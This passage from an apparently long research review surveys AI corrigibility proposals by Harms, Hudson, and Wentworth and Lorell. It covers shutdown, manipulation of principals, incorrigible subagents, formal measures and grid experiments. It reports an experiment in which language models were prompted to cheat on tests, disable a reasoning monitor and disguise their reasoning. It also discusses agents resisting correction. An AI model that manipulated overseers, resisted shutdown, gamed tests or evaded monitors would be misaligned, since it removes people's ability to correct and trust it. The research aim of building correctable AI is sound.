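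**Manipulation.** Suppose Prince orders an agent to shut down and it asks him to confirm. Several ways of asking would seem reasonable to him, but some would lead him to withdraw the order. Harms argues that a merely obedient agent has no basis for choosing between them, and he suspects it would prefer to stay on. Designers could fix the wording of this one question, but not of everything a conversational agent might say, and an agent that learns from results could discover which phrases keep it running. The AI in *Deep Deceptiveness* evaded review in a similar way, using statistics about messages and delays. An agent could thus manipulate people without having the concepts to notice, which makes this premise convincing for any agent that talks freely and learns.

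A simple measure of the principal's power wouldn't be enough to rule out manipulation. For example, Prince, the principal, gets drunk on Fridays, which makes him worse at correcting Cora, the agent. She could drug him to change the habit, and she expects he would approve afterwards. She rejects this because it might shift power from him to her. Instead, she tells him her concerns, and he keeps drinking.

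Definitions of corrigibility differ on whether an agent must look for its own flaws. Arbital's basic version forbids an agent to interfere with correction, deceive its operators or hide its thoughts, but doesn't require it to help them correct it. Harms thinks this requires too little. He regards GPT-3, an early language model, as correctable but not corrigible, because it does nothing to help people find its faults. If the shutdown button breaks and the agent doesn't mention it, people may find out only when they need the button. Soares and colleagues also wanted agents to repair broken safety measures or at least report the fault.

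People or a separate system can also search for the agent's flaws, and may do so better than a weak agent would. The case for having the agent examine itself gets stronger as its thinking becomes harder for outsiders to follow.

Someone has to check the new agents that an agent creates, but it doesn't have to be their creator. If Cora's idea of corrigibility is slightly wrong, she will test her copies against the same wrong idea, and they may all pass. An independent tester might catch the error.

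**Minds and alignment.** Harms's objection to behaviorism rests mainly on this premise. He points out that a ban on modelling minds conflicts with other items on Yudkowsky's list. A machine needs some idea of its operators' perspective to think in concepts they understand, and some idea of their abilities to hand them the decisions they can make. A defender of behaviorism could answer that the designers can settle these things beforehand, with a fixed vocabulary and a list of decisions reserved for people. That would work as long as the designers foresaw what the machine would encounter.

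A behaviorist machine could also test a subagent by pressing its switch and watching it stop. This is enough for a crane's software, but if the subagent can recognise a test, as Ofria's simulated organisms did, the machine would have to consider why the subagent stopped. The argument therefore holds for agents that create capable subagents and check them unaided, but an agent with simpler tools may not have to reason about alignment.

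Harms regards his disagreement with behaviorism as close to irreconcilable. Behaviorism is meant partly to stop a machine from scheming around its operators, while his agent becomes corrigible by thinking a great deal about its principal. One reader of his work warns that an AI studying how self-reflection could make an AI lose its corrigibility is already close to reflecting on itself in that way. The reader would rather have a corrigible AI work on biology than on alignment. If the reader is right, Cora's study of her own origins may be one of the riskier things she does.

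### An agent with no wish to create others

Under Arbital's definition of corrigibility, an agent doesn't have to check its subagents if it has no preference for creating them, modifying itself or passing its thinking to outside systems. The definition also allows an agent to be passive about its own correction, because people might not want an AI that actively helps them shut it down.

An agent that has no preference for creating subagents may still build one because that is the easiest way to finish its job. The indifferent agent of 2015 chose a helper that ignored the button for this reason. To avoid creating subagents, the passive agent would need either no practical reason to delegate or a rule against it, and a rule would bring back Armstrong's question of what counts as a subagent. An agent that keeps learning also keeps modifying itself. The passive design fits a system that doesn't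 learn after training and only gives answers for people to act on, but it is much harder to apply to an agent whose job is to write software.

Harms calls passivity a dead end and thinks it may be the central point on which he and Yudkowsky differ. They may disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Yudkowsky's does one bounded task, so an undetected flaw has little time to cause harm. Harms's agent, Cora, learns and takes new orders indefinitely, so her principal could gradually lose the ability to correct her without anyone intending it.

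### Which parts of a system need this understanding

The numbered argument is about a single agent, but a system can divide the reasoning among its parts. The cranes at Cora's chip factory don't need a model of Prince as long as they stop safely on command. But whoever designs them has to know what stopping safely means, and whoever directs them has to know whether the work is still what Prince asked for. So some part of the system, or a person, needs this understanding wherever the system sets a goal or creates a new part.

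That part must also see enough of the other parts' work. The separate checker in Harms's car example would have missed the hidden AGI even if it had understood corrigibility perfectly, because it couldn't see the designer's thoughts.

Harms doesn't explore this division of labour in his stories. Cora makes full copies of herself even for factory work. This gives Prince more agents that look for flaws, but also more agents that model his mind, and they all share any mistake in Cora's understanding.

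### The hard problem of corrigibility

Harms believes the Cora stories all express one simple idea, and building an agent with this idea is Yudkowsky's hard problem of corrigibility. Arbital describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as an unfinished system whose design may contain errors. The agent should ask before acting on a calculation that gives a drastic action a very high score.

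Ordinary uncertainty about goals wouldn't make an agent behave like this. An agent that only lacked information its programmers had might take their brains apart to get it, or predict their correction and carry it out without them. Arbital's agent lets them make the correction themselves, even if it thinks it knows what they will do.

Such an agent could fill in principles its designers forgot. Yudkowsky imagines it inventing, for example, the principle that people should be able to abort its plans. It would also understand that surprising its operators for the sake of corrigibility doesn't help them much. Arbital suggests that the idea of corrigibility may be the same whether humans, aliens or another AI build the agent, because it doesn't depend on the details of human values. If so, an agent would have one idea to pass on to its subagents instead of a long list of rules.

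Yudkowsky would still leave the idea out of a machine built in haste. He thinks it is much harder to define than his other principles, and that people who could build and trust something so abstract should aim for something closer to human values. Arbital adds that the idea would be hard to test, because an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then draw extreme conclusions from the same principle when it became more intelligent. Arbital recommends many specific safeguards, such as a suspend button, with the general idea as a backup.

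Harms would train an AI for corrigibility in general and let specific behaviours follow from it, because a behaviour that the AI values separately can compete with corrigibility. In his example, a spaceship's captain tells the AI to deactivate while it is repairing the life-support system. An AI with a separate goal of stopping at once may do so without mentioning the repair and endanger the crew, whereas a corrigible AI mentions the repair and offers to finish it first. Harms still wants switches that cut the power, since they work regardless of what the AI values.

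Harms thinks the general idea is simple enough to train for. He argues that it is much simpler than human values, and he expects intelligent people to agree on what Cora should do in ordinary cases. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal*, a supporter's summary, likewise concludes that his examples are clear enough to train an AI to have mostly this goal. Hudson doubts that the examples belong to a single concept.

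That people agree on easy cases is limited evidence about what a model will learn from them. Harms expects a model trained on his examples to memorise particular responses first and then pursue a jumble of aims. Merging those aims into one goal is hard, and he would rely on a long period of experiments to do it. Researchers would gradually expose a fairly weak model to unfamiliar situations, retrain it whenever it behaved incorrigibly, and make it more intelligent only once they were very confident in it.

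### Does learning to be capable work against it?

Harms thinks the best argument against his plan is that corrigibility may be anti-natural, meaning that it conflicts with what capable goal-seeking favours. An agent that learns to solve problems also learns to protect its mind and body from interference. Even Cora needs this habit, for example to take shelter from an electromagnetic pulse that would destroy her circuits. But she has to make an exception for Prince, even though most of what she learns supports the general rule. In 2024, Harms knew of no published experiment that demonstrated this effect. *0. CAST* leaves open whether it would outweigh the opposite tendency, which Christiano calls a basin of attraction, for a nearly corrigible agent to help people correct it further.

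Other researchers are more pessimistic. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, formerly of MIRI, doubts that attempting CAST would improve a superintelligent AI's behaviour on a sufficiently early try. A reply to the question *Any corrigibility naysayers outside of MIRI?* suggests that people would first need an aligned superintelligence to build a corrigible one, which would make corrigibility useless as a first target. Like Harms's optimism, both judgements are about systems that nobody has built.

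### A plan for training language models

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose initial tests of the idea. Researchers would train language models on examples of corrigible behaviour, reward them using feedback from people and other models, and attack them to find incorrigible responses. They would then apply the methods that worked to models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to see whether corrigibility persists in larger models.

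Under the plan, researchers would compare models that learn who their principal is from a long conversation, a standing prompt, an external memory or changes to their weights. In another test, the principal tells the model to be helpful, harmless and honest with outside users, and later gives an order that conflicts with this. The model passes if it follows the first instruction well but gives the later order priority.

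The training text uses "anapartistic", a word Yudkowsky invented, instead of "corrigibility", because models associate "corrigibility" with ethics, long-term planning and balancing many people's interests. It includes short stories labelled as true or false examples. In one true example, an agent closes an open refrigerator and tells its principal, in case there was a reason to leave it open. In one false example, a principal orders an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the tins to a food bank. This example is false because the agent is pursuing an aim of its own. In another false example, an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust.

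This last example shows how much depends on the principal's character, and Harms says misuse is probably the approach's greatest flaw. Potham and Harms recommend technical limits that block certain harmful actions no matter what the principal orders. CAST implies that these limits would have to work from outside the model, because wanting to refuse some orders would give the model a second goal.

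In an interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Harms said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time, and he called for more empirical work. He also called his own agenda extremely dangerous and said that slowing down AI development would be much wiser.

### The flaw in Harms's formal measure

The 2025 plan cites Harms's 2024 work in describing one method, which would reward a model according to a mathematical measure of corrigibility. Later in 2025, Harms reported that an agent maximising his measure would have a reason to ruin the universe.

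The measure is meant to capture the principal's power, or how much better things turn out when the principal's action expresses a given set of values. Let $v$ be the values that judge the outcome and $v'$ the values the principal actually holds, both drawn at random from the same fixed distribution. Let $f(h,s)$ be the outcome the AI brings about when the principal holds values $h$ but acts on values $s$. If actions fully reveal the values behind them, the measure simplifies to

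$$\text{power}=E\big[\,v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\,\big].$$

In the first term, the principal acts on $v$, the values used to judge the outcome, while in the second, the principal acts on the values they hold, which may differ from $v$. Harms subtracted the second term as a baseline of no power, and he expected the AI to score best by doing whatever the principal requested through their actions.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Prince wants either tea or coffee, each with probability one half, and the AI knows which. Serving the right drink scores 1, the wrong drink 0, and poison −100. One version of the AI always serves what he orders. The other serves what he orders when it differs from what he wants, and poisons him when it matches.

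| | Serves what he orders | Poisons him if order and wish match |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ and $v'$ are the same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| $v$ and $v'$ differ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−100) = 101 |
| Power (the average) | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| What Prince gets when he orders what he wants | His drink | Poison |

People usually order what they want, so the AI with the much higher score would nearly always poison Prince. The minus sign turns a terrible result in the second term into a gain, and the harm cancels out when the two sets of values are the same.

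Without the second term, the obedient AI scores 1 and the poisoner −49.5. Harms considered dropping the term but found that this would create another problem. When an order is unclear, the AI would lean towards whatever people typically want, and it might gather power until it could settle what the principal meant. He kept the formula only as a cautionary tale. None of the researchers who had read it seemed to have noticed the flaw, though he says few had examined the mathematics closely. An agent that had to certify its successors by a formal definition would face the same risk of approving something disastrous.

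Harms also withdrew his support for the idea of a basin of attraction. Two agents can behave almost equally well and still need very different internal designs, so the last step to full corrigibility might require building a nearly new mind, and changes that large could easily lose the corrigibility already achieved. He also became less hopeful about finding flaws through tests. A mechanic may stop an engine's worrying noise without repairing the fault, and normally finds out when somebody drives the car. With a powerful AI, finding out that way could be a catastrophe, so developers would need a theory that told them what to look for. He still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values.

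### What could break such an agent

Harms lists things that could go wrong even after people build a corrigible, somewhat superhuman agent, including political fights over who controls it, clever adversaries, and attempts to make it good as well as corrigible. He also warns against giving it tasks of indefinite scope and duration, having it train copies or successors, and telling it to think hard in directions people can't follow.

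These last three warnings call for limits on scope and reasoning. Harms had argued that such limits follow from corrigibility, but here corrigibility also depends on people keeping to them. He had earlier seen nothing wrong with an order to guard a tomb forever, a task of indefinite duration. He expects the agent to warn its principal about all these dangers, but the principal can still overrule it, as Prince did when he insisted on the copies.

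Reasoning that people can't follow may be the hardest of these dangers to avoid. Harms compares the situation to serving a preschool child, for whom he would mostly do nothing, or spend days discussing a decision that he could carry out in minutes. He estimates a perhaps 25 per cent chance that people will need a corrigible AGI to work at speeds and complexities beyond what a team of wise operators can check. Cora's solution of forgetting the beliefs that Prince can't follow would then be little use, because people might need those beliefs.

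## Hudson's minimal corrigibility: accepting changes and nothing more

Harms requires a corrigible agent to search for its own flaws, warn its principal about them and test every agent it makes. In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson (2024) requires only that the agent not resist when people shut it down or change its goal. He treats everything else people want from a corrigible agent, including corrigible subagents, as a separate problem.

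In Hudson's account, shutdown and a change of goal are equivalent. Changing an agent's goal amounts to shutting it down and starting a different agent in its place, and shutting it down amounts to giving it the goal of stopping at once. Hudson was responding more to the 2015 paper than to Harms, and considers that paper's approach too broad, whereas Harms considers it too narrow.

### One requirement out of five

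| Requirement of 2015 | What Hudson does with it |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down on command | Drops it, because it follows from the second |
| 2. Don't prevent a press | Keeps it as the whole definition |
| 3. Don't cause a press | Treats it as a matter of usefulness, and weakens it |
| 4. Build only agents that also obey shutdown | Moves it to safe exploration |
| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Drops it, because it only says that there is a goal to make corrigible |

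The first requirement follows from the second once people have set up a channel for shutdown. This is clearest when the switch cuts the power, since an agent that doesn't interfere will stop. If the channel is only a message that the agent reads, the first requirement follows only if ignoring the message counts as resisting it.

The third requirement rules out an agent that doesn't resist shutdown only because it is rewarded so highly for being shut down that it wants nothing else. Such an agent would be useless. Hudson thinks the requirement goes too far, because people sometimes want an agent to get itself switched off or modified, for example when it finds a fault in itself. A weaker version would stop designers from making shutdown a goal in itself but let the agent seek it as a means to another goal.

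One reader pointed out that the 2015 paper also forbids an agent to manipulate its programmers. Hudson, who had used a shorter list from the same paper, replied that manipulation, like subagents, should be treated as a safe exploration problem because its effects would be drastic and permanent.

### Hudson's test for what to keep

Hudson keeps only the part of corrigibility that is anti-natural, meaning that a ranking of end states can't straightforwardly capture it. Designers can write any other property into the utility function, for example by ranking a world without oxygen last. But almost any ranking gives an agent a reason to stop people from replacing it.

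*Simplifying Corrigibility* uses this distinction to reconcile two views. The first, which is close to Christiano's, is that an AI that wants roughly what people want will make itself more corrigible, because people want that. The second is that such an AI may give up being correctable for a while if this serves its long-term values. Hudson proposes a compromise: an AI that wants roughly the right things and doesn't resist modification will try to acquire the other properties people want. The lack of resistance won't arise this way, so it needs an explicit solution, or at least a convincing account of how training would produce it.

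A reader objected that accepting changes is natural for an agent whose goal is to find out what people want and do it. Such an agent would treat a shutdown command as evidence of a serious mistake in its research. Hudson replied that this works only if the right utility function is already among the candidates the agent is considering. If it isn't, every candidate gives the agent a reason to stop people from adding the right one. The reader compared the agent to a scientist, who can improve a theory without having the true one among the candidates. Hudson answered that an approximate goal, unlike a scientist's approximate theory, makes the agent resist refinement.

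Another reader thought that an AI that follows instructions would need no separate corrigibility, because its principal could instruct it to accept changes. Hudson doubted this because there are many ways to follow instructions. An agent that prioritizes earlier instructions won't obey a later instruction to change its priorities. An agent that tries to follow as many instructions as possible might seize power and have trillions of easy instructions issued to it every second. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about how close the designers' starting point would have to be to the right version of instruction-following. Hudson's minimal corrigibility is therefore different from obedience, whereas Harms's agent Cora treats every order as a correction.

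### Subagents as safe exploration

Hudson agrees that it would be disastrous for a corrigible AI to create an incorrigible one, but calls this a failure of safe exploration, which means avoiding drastic or irreversible actions while an agent's goals may still be wrong. Hudson puts steering an asteroid 1,000 kilometres wide into the Earth, starting a nuclear war and releasing a deadly airborne virus in the same category. These would be comparably bad, and nobody would call them failures of corrigibility.

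This suggests changing the whole utility function to favour low-impact outcomes that people can reverse, rather than penalizing only the creation of incorrigible agents. End states would rank higher the more they resembled the initial state and the easier it was to return to it. Hudson argues that this is not anti-natural, and cites as evidence that people mostly resist changes to their values but tend to be overcautious about important decisions.

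The two helpers from the 2015 problem show how the remedy would work. The obedient one is worth 9 units of normal utility and the one that ignores the button is worth 10. If the designers subtract 2 units from the normal utility of any plan that is hard to reverse, the helper that ignores the button is worth only 8, so the agent builds the obedient one. The compensating term doesn't cancel this penalty, because the penalty is part of the normal utility that an indifferent agent still maximises.

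Applying the penalty requires working out which helper deserves it. If nobody presses the button, both helpers move the same earth and leave the site looking the same, so they differ only in how hard they would be to stop. If a helper can recognise a test, the agent can't tell how hard that helper would be to stop without working out why it behaves as it does. Measuring impact therefore raises the same question about alignment as the fourth requirement.

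Hudson's approach removes some of the difficulty because the agent no longer has to decide what counts as a subagent. Armstrong's locked shares would incur a penalty because nobody can sell them, and a stream that nobody can turn back would incur one too. A harmless helper that can pour only ten buckets could pass even if it had no switch. The agent could also avoid most of the hard reasoning by treating any helper it didn't understand as irreversible, though it would then refuse to build many of the most useful ones.

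A literal ranking by similarity to the initial state also doesn't distinguish the agent's own effects from other people's. If the neighbours are building a road, the road makes the end state less like the initial one, so the agent has a reason to stop them. Designers could count only the changes the agent causes, but this would require comparing the result with what would have happened without the agent, which takes more than a ranking of end states.

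Hudson had no solution ready in 2024. He at first wrote that he knew of nobody working on safe exploration, and later edited the post to mention one talk on the subject. Hudson still thought the division was worthwhile because two simpler problems are usually easier to solve than one large one, and researchers can work on them in parallel. The division also makes older proposals more attractive. The 2015 paper had rejected utility indifference largely because of its effect on subagents. If that problem is handled separately, the remaining objections are that the agent may manipulate information, that nobody knows how to build the method into current systems, and that it depends on an exact balance.

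### Modifier or goal

Hudson and Harms had discussed their differences shortly before the post appeared. Hudson sees corrigibility as a modifier that designers can apply to many goals. For example, they could make either a paperclip maximiser or a diamond maximiser corrigible. Hudson would start with the most basic requirement, look for the gaps it left and fill them one at a time.

Harms asked what a corrigible paperclip maximiser would do if it could either make a paperclip or write a useful report on its own possible flaws, but not both. In his view, an agent can always be more corrigible by spending time, money or energy on being more transparent or careful instead of on making paperclips, so one that made the paperclip would be only "semi-corrigible". Hudson answered that it would simply be corrigible, and that writing useful reports about itself is a separate property that designers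 may also want.

That part of the dispute is mostly about terminology, but Harms also raised a practical objection. He counts it as an advantage that an AI trained only to accept shutdown has a simpler target, but he expects trouble when developers try to add further properties. If they reward it for not manipulating people, it may imitate honesty to protect the goal it already has, then stop when stopping is no longer risky. However, he was describing an AI that maximises its own shutdownability, while Hudson's agent is only supposed to lack a reason to resist. A modifier that achieved this would also answer Harms's general objection to combining corrigibility with another goal.

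### Manipulation and the ranking of end states

In the discussion below *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Harms questioned whether a ranking of end states could rule out manipulation. He asked how anyone could tell from the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032, if the utility function depends only on physical facts about some future time. Hudson conceded that the tools to make an AI's actions low-impact and reversible don't exist yet. If researchers develop them, they could prevent manipulation in the short term and use that time to turn a corrigible AI into a fully aligned one.

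Harms also asked what "straightforwardly" meant in Hudson's definition. Suppose an AI moves around a grid, eating apples and never coming within five squares of a flag. Engineers could easily build such an AI, but no ranking of end states captures its goal, because its final position doesn't show which squares it crossed. Hudson replied that an end state could include the whole history that led to it, so a ranking could put every history that involves manipulation at the bottom. Designers can list every forbidden path on a small grid, but they can't list every way in which a superintelligent AI might manipulate somebody.

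Harms wasn't satisfied, because developers can train a robot to do backflips by rewarding each one as it happens, without listing all possible backflips or checking the end state. Hudson thought the crucial difference was that the robot only has to learn some kinds of backflip, whereas an AI has to avoid every kind of manipulation. Training an AI to avoid one particular kind is probably feasible.

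This exchange weakens the case for treating manipulation as a safe exploration problem. By Hudson's own account, designers can't rule out manipulation with an ordinary ranking of end states, so it meets the test for being anti-natural. The case is stronger for subagents, because a rogue subagent will often still be running when the ranking applies, while a person whose mind an AI has changed may look like anyone else.

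Harms uses "anti-natural" more broadly, for anything that works against the habits that training for competence produces. One of his examples is a mind that thinks only locally, so in his sense some limits on reasoning that might make an agent safer are themselves anti-natural. A preference for low impact could be easy to write into a ranking, as Hudson says, but hard to preserve as training makes an agent more capable.

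### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson later constructed such a modifier in *Corrigibility Transformation*, which appeared in revised form at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The modifier turns nearly any goal into a corrigible one. In the paper's mathematical setting, the agent starts each step in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward. Its goal $G$ consists of a rule for rewards and a discount factor $\gamma$, which determines how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the present step counts. $Q_G(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect under $G$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible.

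Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if updates could never change its goal. The definition covers only updates through channels that the designers have chosen, so an agent may still defend itself against a hacker. The construction has four steps:

1. Make $Q_G(s,a)$ the immediate reward for each action and set the discount factor to 0. The agent chooses the same actions as before, including any that block updates, because each action's long-run value is now its reward.
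2. Let the agent decide, along with each action, whether to reject any update that arrives. Write $a_0$ for an action with rejection and $a_1$ for the same action with acceptance. Since rejection is free, the agent has no reason to pay for blocking the channel.
3. Reward each action as if the agent had rejected updates, whether or not it did. The agent is now indifferent between rejecting and accepting.
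4. Add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting.

The result is a new goal $G_C$ with a discount factor of 0 and the reward

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[i=1],$$

where the last term equals $\delta$ if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them.

Take the paperclip maximiser again, which makes 1,000 paperclips if it keeps running, 400 if its operators stop it at noon and 990 if it blocks the switch. Suppose the maximiser is certain that they will use the switch, and let the bonus be 1.

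| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and reject shutdown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Work and accept shutdown | 400 | 1,001 |
| Block the switch and reject shutdown | 990 | 990 |
| Block the switch and accept shutdown | 990 | 991 |

Under the original goal, the agent works and ignores the command to stop. Under the new goal, it works until noon, then accepts the command and stops with 400 paperclips. Its reward is still 1,001, because the reward depends on a prediction and not on how many paperclips it makes. It also has no reason to provoke a shutdown, since it receives the bonus for being willing to accept one, even if nobody uses the switch.

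Like utility indifference, Hudson's method scores actions by what would happen without an interruption, but the agent assumes that it would ignore a press of the button, rather than that nobody presses it. Assuming that nobody presses the button gave an agent under utility indifference a reason to build an arm that pressed it whenever a coin landed tails. Hudson's agent has no reason to build the arm, because if it would ignore the press, the coin is worth 5 on average with or without the arm.

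The definition of corrigibility concerns the agent's reasons for acting, so it doesn't guarantee that the switch survives. If the switch contained enough wire for 20 paperclips, taking it apart would yield 1,010 paperclips, or a reward of 1,011 with the bonus. The agent would dismantle it and still count as corrigible, because it would do the same if nobody could ever shut it down. Carey had found a similar weakness in a cruder form of indifference. Hudson warns that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage agents from blocking updates when doing so loses them no reward, so designers have to ensure that disrupting the update channel lowers the agent's reward.

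### What Hudson proves

The main theorem in *Corrigibility Transformation* applies to every basic goal, meaning one that places no value on its own survival. The transformed version of such a goal is corrigible, and an agent pursuing it performs just as well by the original standard until somebody sends an update. The claim about performance assumes that the world responds the same way whichever goal the agent has. People may treat agents differently according to their goals, but Hudson expects this to favour corrigible agents, because people will be more willing to cooperate with them. The result also holds when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, as long as it can observe its own goal.

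Another result covers agents that tamper with their own beliefs or goals. An agent rewarded according to its own predictions might have a reason to make itself expect good outcomes. Designers can prevent this by giving the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries it out. The reward then depends on the beliefs and goal the agent has before acting, so any change the action makes to them comes too late to increase the reward.

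Hudson also proves that the transformed goal lets people override an action midway. Under a further condition, any goal with this property must be non-consequentialist, which means roughly that its rewards can't depend on an action's actual results. This resembles the 2024 claim that a ranking of end states can't capture a lack of resistance.

The transformed agent is myopic only in the technical sense that it cares about one reward at a time. That reward is a forecast of everything the action would achieve under the original goal, so the agent needs as much foresight as before and can work on tasks just as large. Yudkowsky's short stages do limit what each instance of a machine considers, but this lowers performance, which Hudson wanted to avoid.

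The agent also doesn't have to reason about alignment or understand why people might want to correct it in order to accept an update. It compares the same forecast with and without a bonus, so it prefers acceptance even if the forecast is badly wrong. But it won't necessarily tell people about a fault or avoid causing damage when it shuts down. Hudson leaves both to the goal designers first give the agent.

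### Training an agent this way

Designers can rarely calculate $Q_G$ exactly, so Hudson would train a neural network to estimate it. One part of the network, the actor, chooses actions while another, the critic, predicts their value. The two share most of the network, so it is reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the agent's beliefs.

The critic has to predict what would happen if the agent rejected updates, but a well-trained agent seldom rejects them. Hudson's solution is for the critic to learn from cases where nobody sends an update, because rejecting and accepting then lead to the same results. A critic might also make false predictions about actions the agent doesn't take, to steer it towards actions that are easier to predict. To avoid this, Hudson would have two critics compete.

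Designers still have to give the agent a working power to refuse correction, and a partly trained agent could use it before learning not to. Designers could limit the damage by giving the agent this power only some of the time. Hudson hopes that agents will learn acceptance early, since the bonus rewards it with every action, and will keep it while training changes their other aims. If so, Harms's worry about adding further properties would be much weaker.

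### Agents that create agents

The 2024 post had excluded subagents from corrigibility, but *Corrigibility Transformation* includes them again. Hudson writes that a corrigible agent is of little value if it soon replaces itself with a more capable one that isn't corrigible. An extension of the method aims for recursive corrigibility, meaning that the agent is corrigible and so are any agents it has a reason to create, and any agents those have a reason to create.

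An agent may have two reasons to create an incorrigible helper. A corrigible one may take more resources to build, as in the 2015 problem. It may also achieve less, because people may change its goal before it finishes the job.

The simplest remedy is a large penalty for creating incorrigible agents, but this can make an agent avoid creating helpers even where they would be very useful. Hudson therefore lets each agent freely reject updates to the agents it creates, the agents those create, and so on, as well as updates to itself. An update takes effect only if the agent being updated and all its predecessors accept it.

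The mathematics needs a list, $A_{NRC}$, of all the actions that create agents without recursive corrigibility. Hudson first defines a goal $G_P$ that subtracts a penalty $\delta_P$ for these actions:

$$R_P(s,a)=Q_G(s,a)-\delta_P\cdot\mathbf{1}[a\in A_{NRC}].$$

The penalty has to exceed the largest advantage that any action on the list could have over any action not on it. Hudson then applies the original transformation to $G_P$:

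$$R_{RC}(s,a_i)=Q_{G_P}(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[i=1].$$

In the example of the two helpers, suppose the agent expects its operators to stop the obedient one partway through the job, which reduces its value from 9 to 5. The penalty then has to be more than 5, so let it be 6, and let the bonus for accepting updates be 1.

| | Obedient helper | Helper that ignores updates |
|---|---|---|
| Value if people stop the obedient helper | 5 | 10 |
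| Value if the agent could reject updates to it | 9 | 10 |
| After the penalty | 9 | 4 |
| With the bonus for accepting updates | 10 | 5 |

The agent builds the obedient helper and then lets people stop it. The power to reject updates removes the second reason for preferring an incorrigible helper, and the penalty addresses what remains of the first reason.

The approach works only if the list is complete. Suppose a supplier also sells a helper that ignores updates and is worth 9.5 to the agent, and the designers forgot to put buying on the list. With the bonus, this option scores 10.5 and beats the obedient helper. Hudson notes that an agent will give up value to get round the list on a technicality, up to the amount it would lose by obeying. The power to reject updates reduces that loss from 5 units to 1, so fewer loopholes are worth using, but it doesn't help designers find them.

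In 2024, Hudson recommended a general preference for reversible outcomes rather than a penalty for one class of actions, but the extension uses such a penalty. The agent can use the list instead of judging whether a helper would accept correction, but the designers have to make that judgement for every action in advance. Armstrong's locked shares show how hard that could be. Hudson describes this model as more stylized than the rest and says that defining secondary agents will require further research on the boundaries of agents.

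Unanimous approval may also be fragile. An update to the tenth agent in a line needs ten acceptances. If each agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the update fails almost 10 per cent of the time, and a single ancestor that always refuses could block corrections to every agent after it. The theorem excludes such refusals because it assumes that every agent acts on the transformed goal. Hudson acknowledges that the infrastructure for such a system may be hard to build.

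### Tests on grids

Hudson tested the basic transformation, without the extension to secondary agents, on small neural networks. In the first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile had a 90 per cent chance of sending a shutdown signal. One tile sent its signal through the proper channel and the other didn't. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button, and most versions could also reject the proper signal. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the improper tile and accept a proper shutdown.

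The table gives the percentage of 64 training runs in which each version did the following when both tiles were active at the start.

| Version | Accepted proper shutdown | Rejected it | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6 | 78 | 11 |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9 | 75 | 11 |
| No power to reject | 0 | 0 | 63 |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89 | 0 | 3 |

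The proper tile sent a signal only 90 per cent of the time, and the transformed agent accepted shutdown almost whenever it could. The version without the power to reject usually disabled the tile instead, which is the behaviour that the power to reject should prevent. However, the large reward was 128 points, compared with 32 for reaching the goal, so accepting shutdown should have been the better choice for that version too. It evidently didn't learn to pursue the reward, so its failure is little evidence of how well a properly trained rival would do.

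The second experiment tested a change of goal. An agent earned a point for every fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make it pick only ripe ones. Over 32 training runs, the transformed agents accepted 95 to 98 per cent of updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while standard agents accepted about 5 per cent. Agents that couldn't reject updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised fruits, compared with 7.8 for standard agents, and also picked fewer ripe ones. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but agents trained with it accepted 74 per cent of updates when fruit was scarce.

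### A test on language models

In the third experiment, Hudson gave each of three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, 64 programming problems with tests that no honest solution could pass. The prompt told the models to cheat and to avoid being caught by a monitor, another model that read their reasoning. One version of the prompt let them turn the monitor off. Another version described the transformation in words and told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it.

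| Model | Disabled the monitor when allowed | Disabled it under the transformed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% |

GPT-OSS-120B had a lower rate partly because it often refused the task. The transformed prompt also made the models less secretive. When Kimi-K2.5 had no way to disable the monitor, it tried to disguise its reasoning in 42 per cent of cases under the original prompt and 0.2 per cent under the transformed one. It cheated on the tests about as often under both prompts.

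These results suggest that a model makes less effort to find a hard way to escape oversight when it imagines having an easy one. But the prompt told the models not to disable the monitor, so the drop in the table mostly shows that they followed instructions. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting, because the prompt didn't forbid it. In this experiment, nobody updated the models' goals or trained them on transformed rewards. Hudson regards the training results as preliminary and doesn't yet have conditions that guarantee an agent will learn the intended goal.

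Even an agent that had learned minimal corrigibility perfectly could do permanent damage before anyone corrected it, which is why Hudson still wants research on cautious behaviour. People also have to know what correction to make. If an AI's work is beyond their understanding, they may have no better goal to give it. If society has come to depend on the AI, switching it off could do more harm than leaving it on.

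## Wentworth and Lorell: subagents as tools

Hudson reduces corrigibility to accepting updates and leaves the other things people want from a corrigible agent to separate research. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, look for one idea that would explain why those things belong together. Existing lists of corrigibility principles seem to them like scattered wishlists. Yudkowsky had hinted at a more unified idea, in which an AI could imagine that it is building a sub-AI while being prone to errors itself, and ask how it would want the sub-AI to behave. In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) propose a more down-to-earth idea, that a thing is corrigible exactly insofar as people can usefully think of it as a tool. Their main example is a screwdriver.

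### Gaps in a plan

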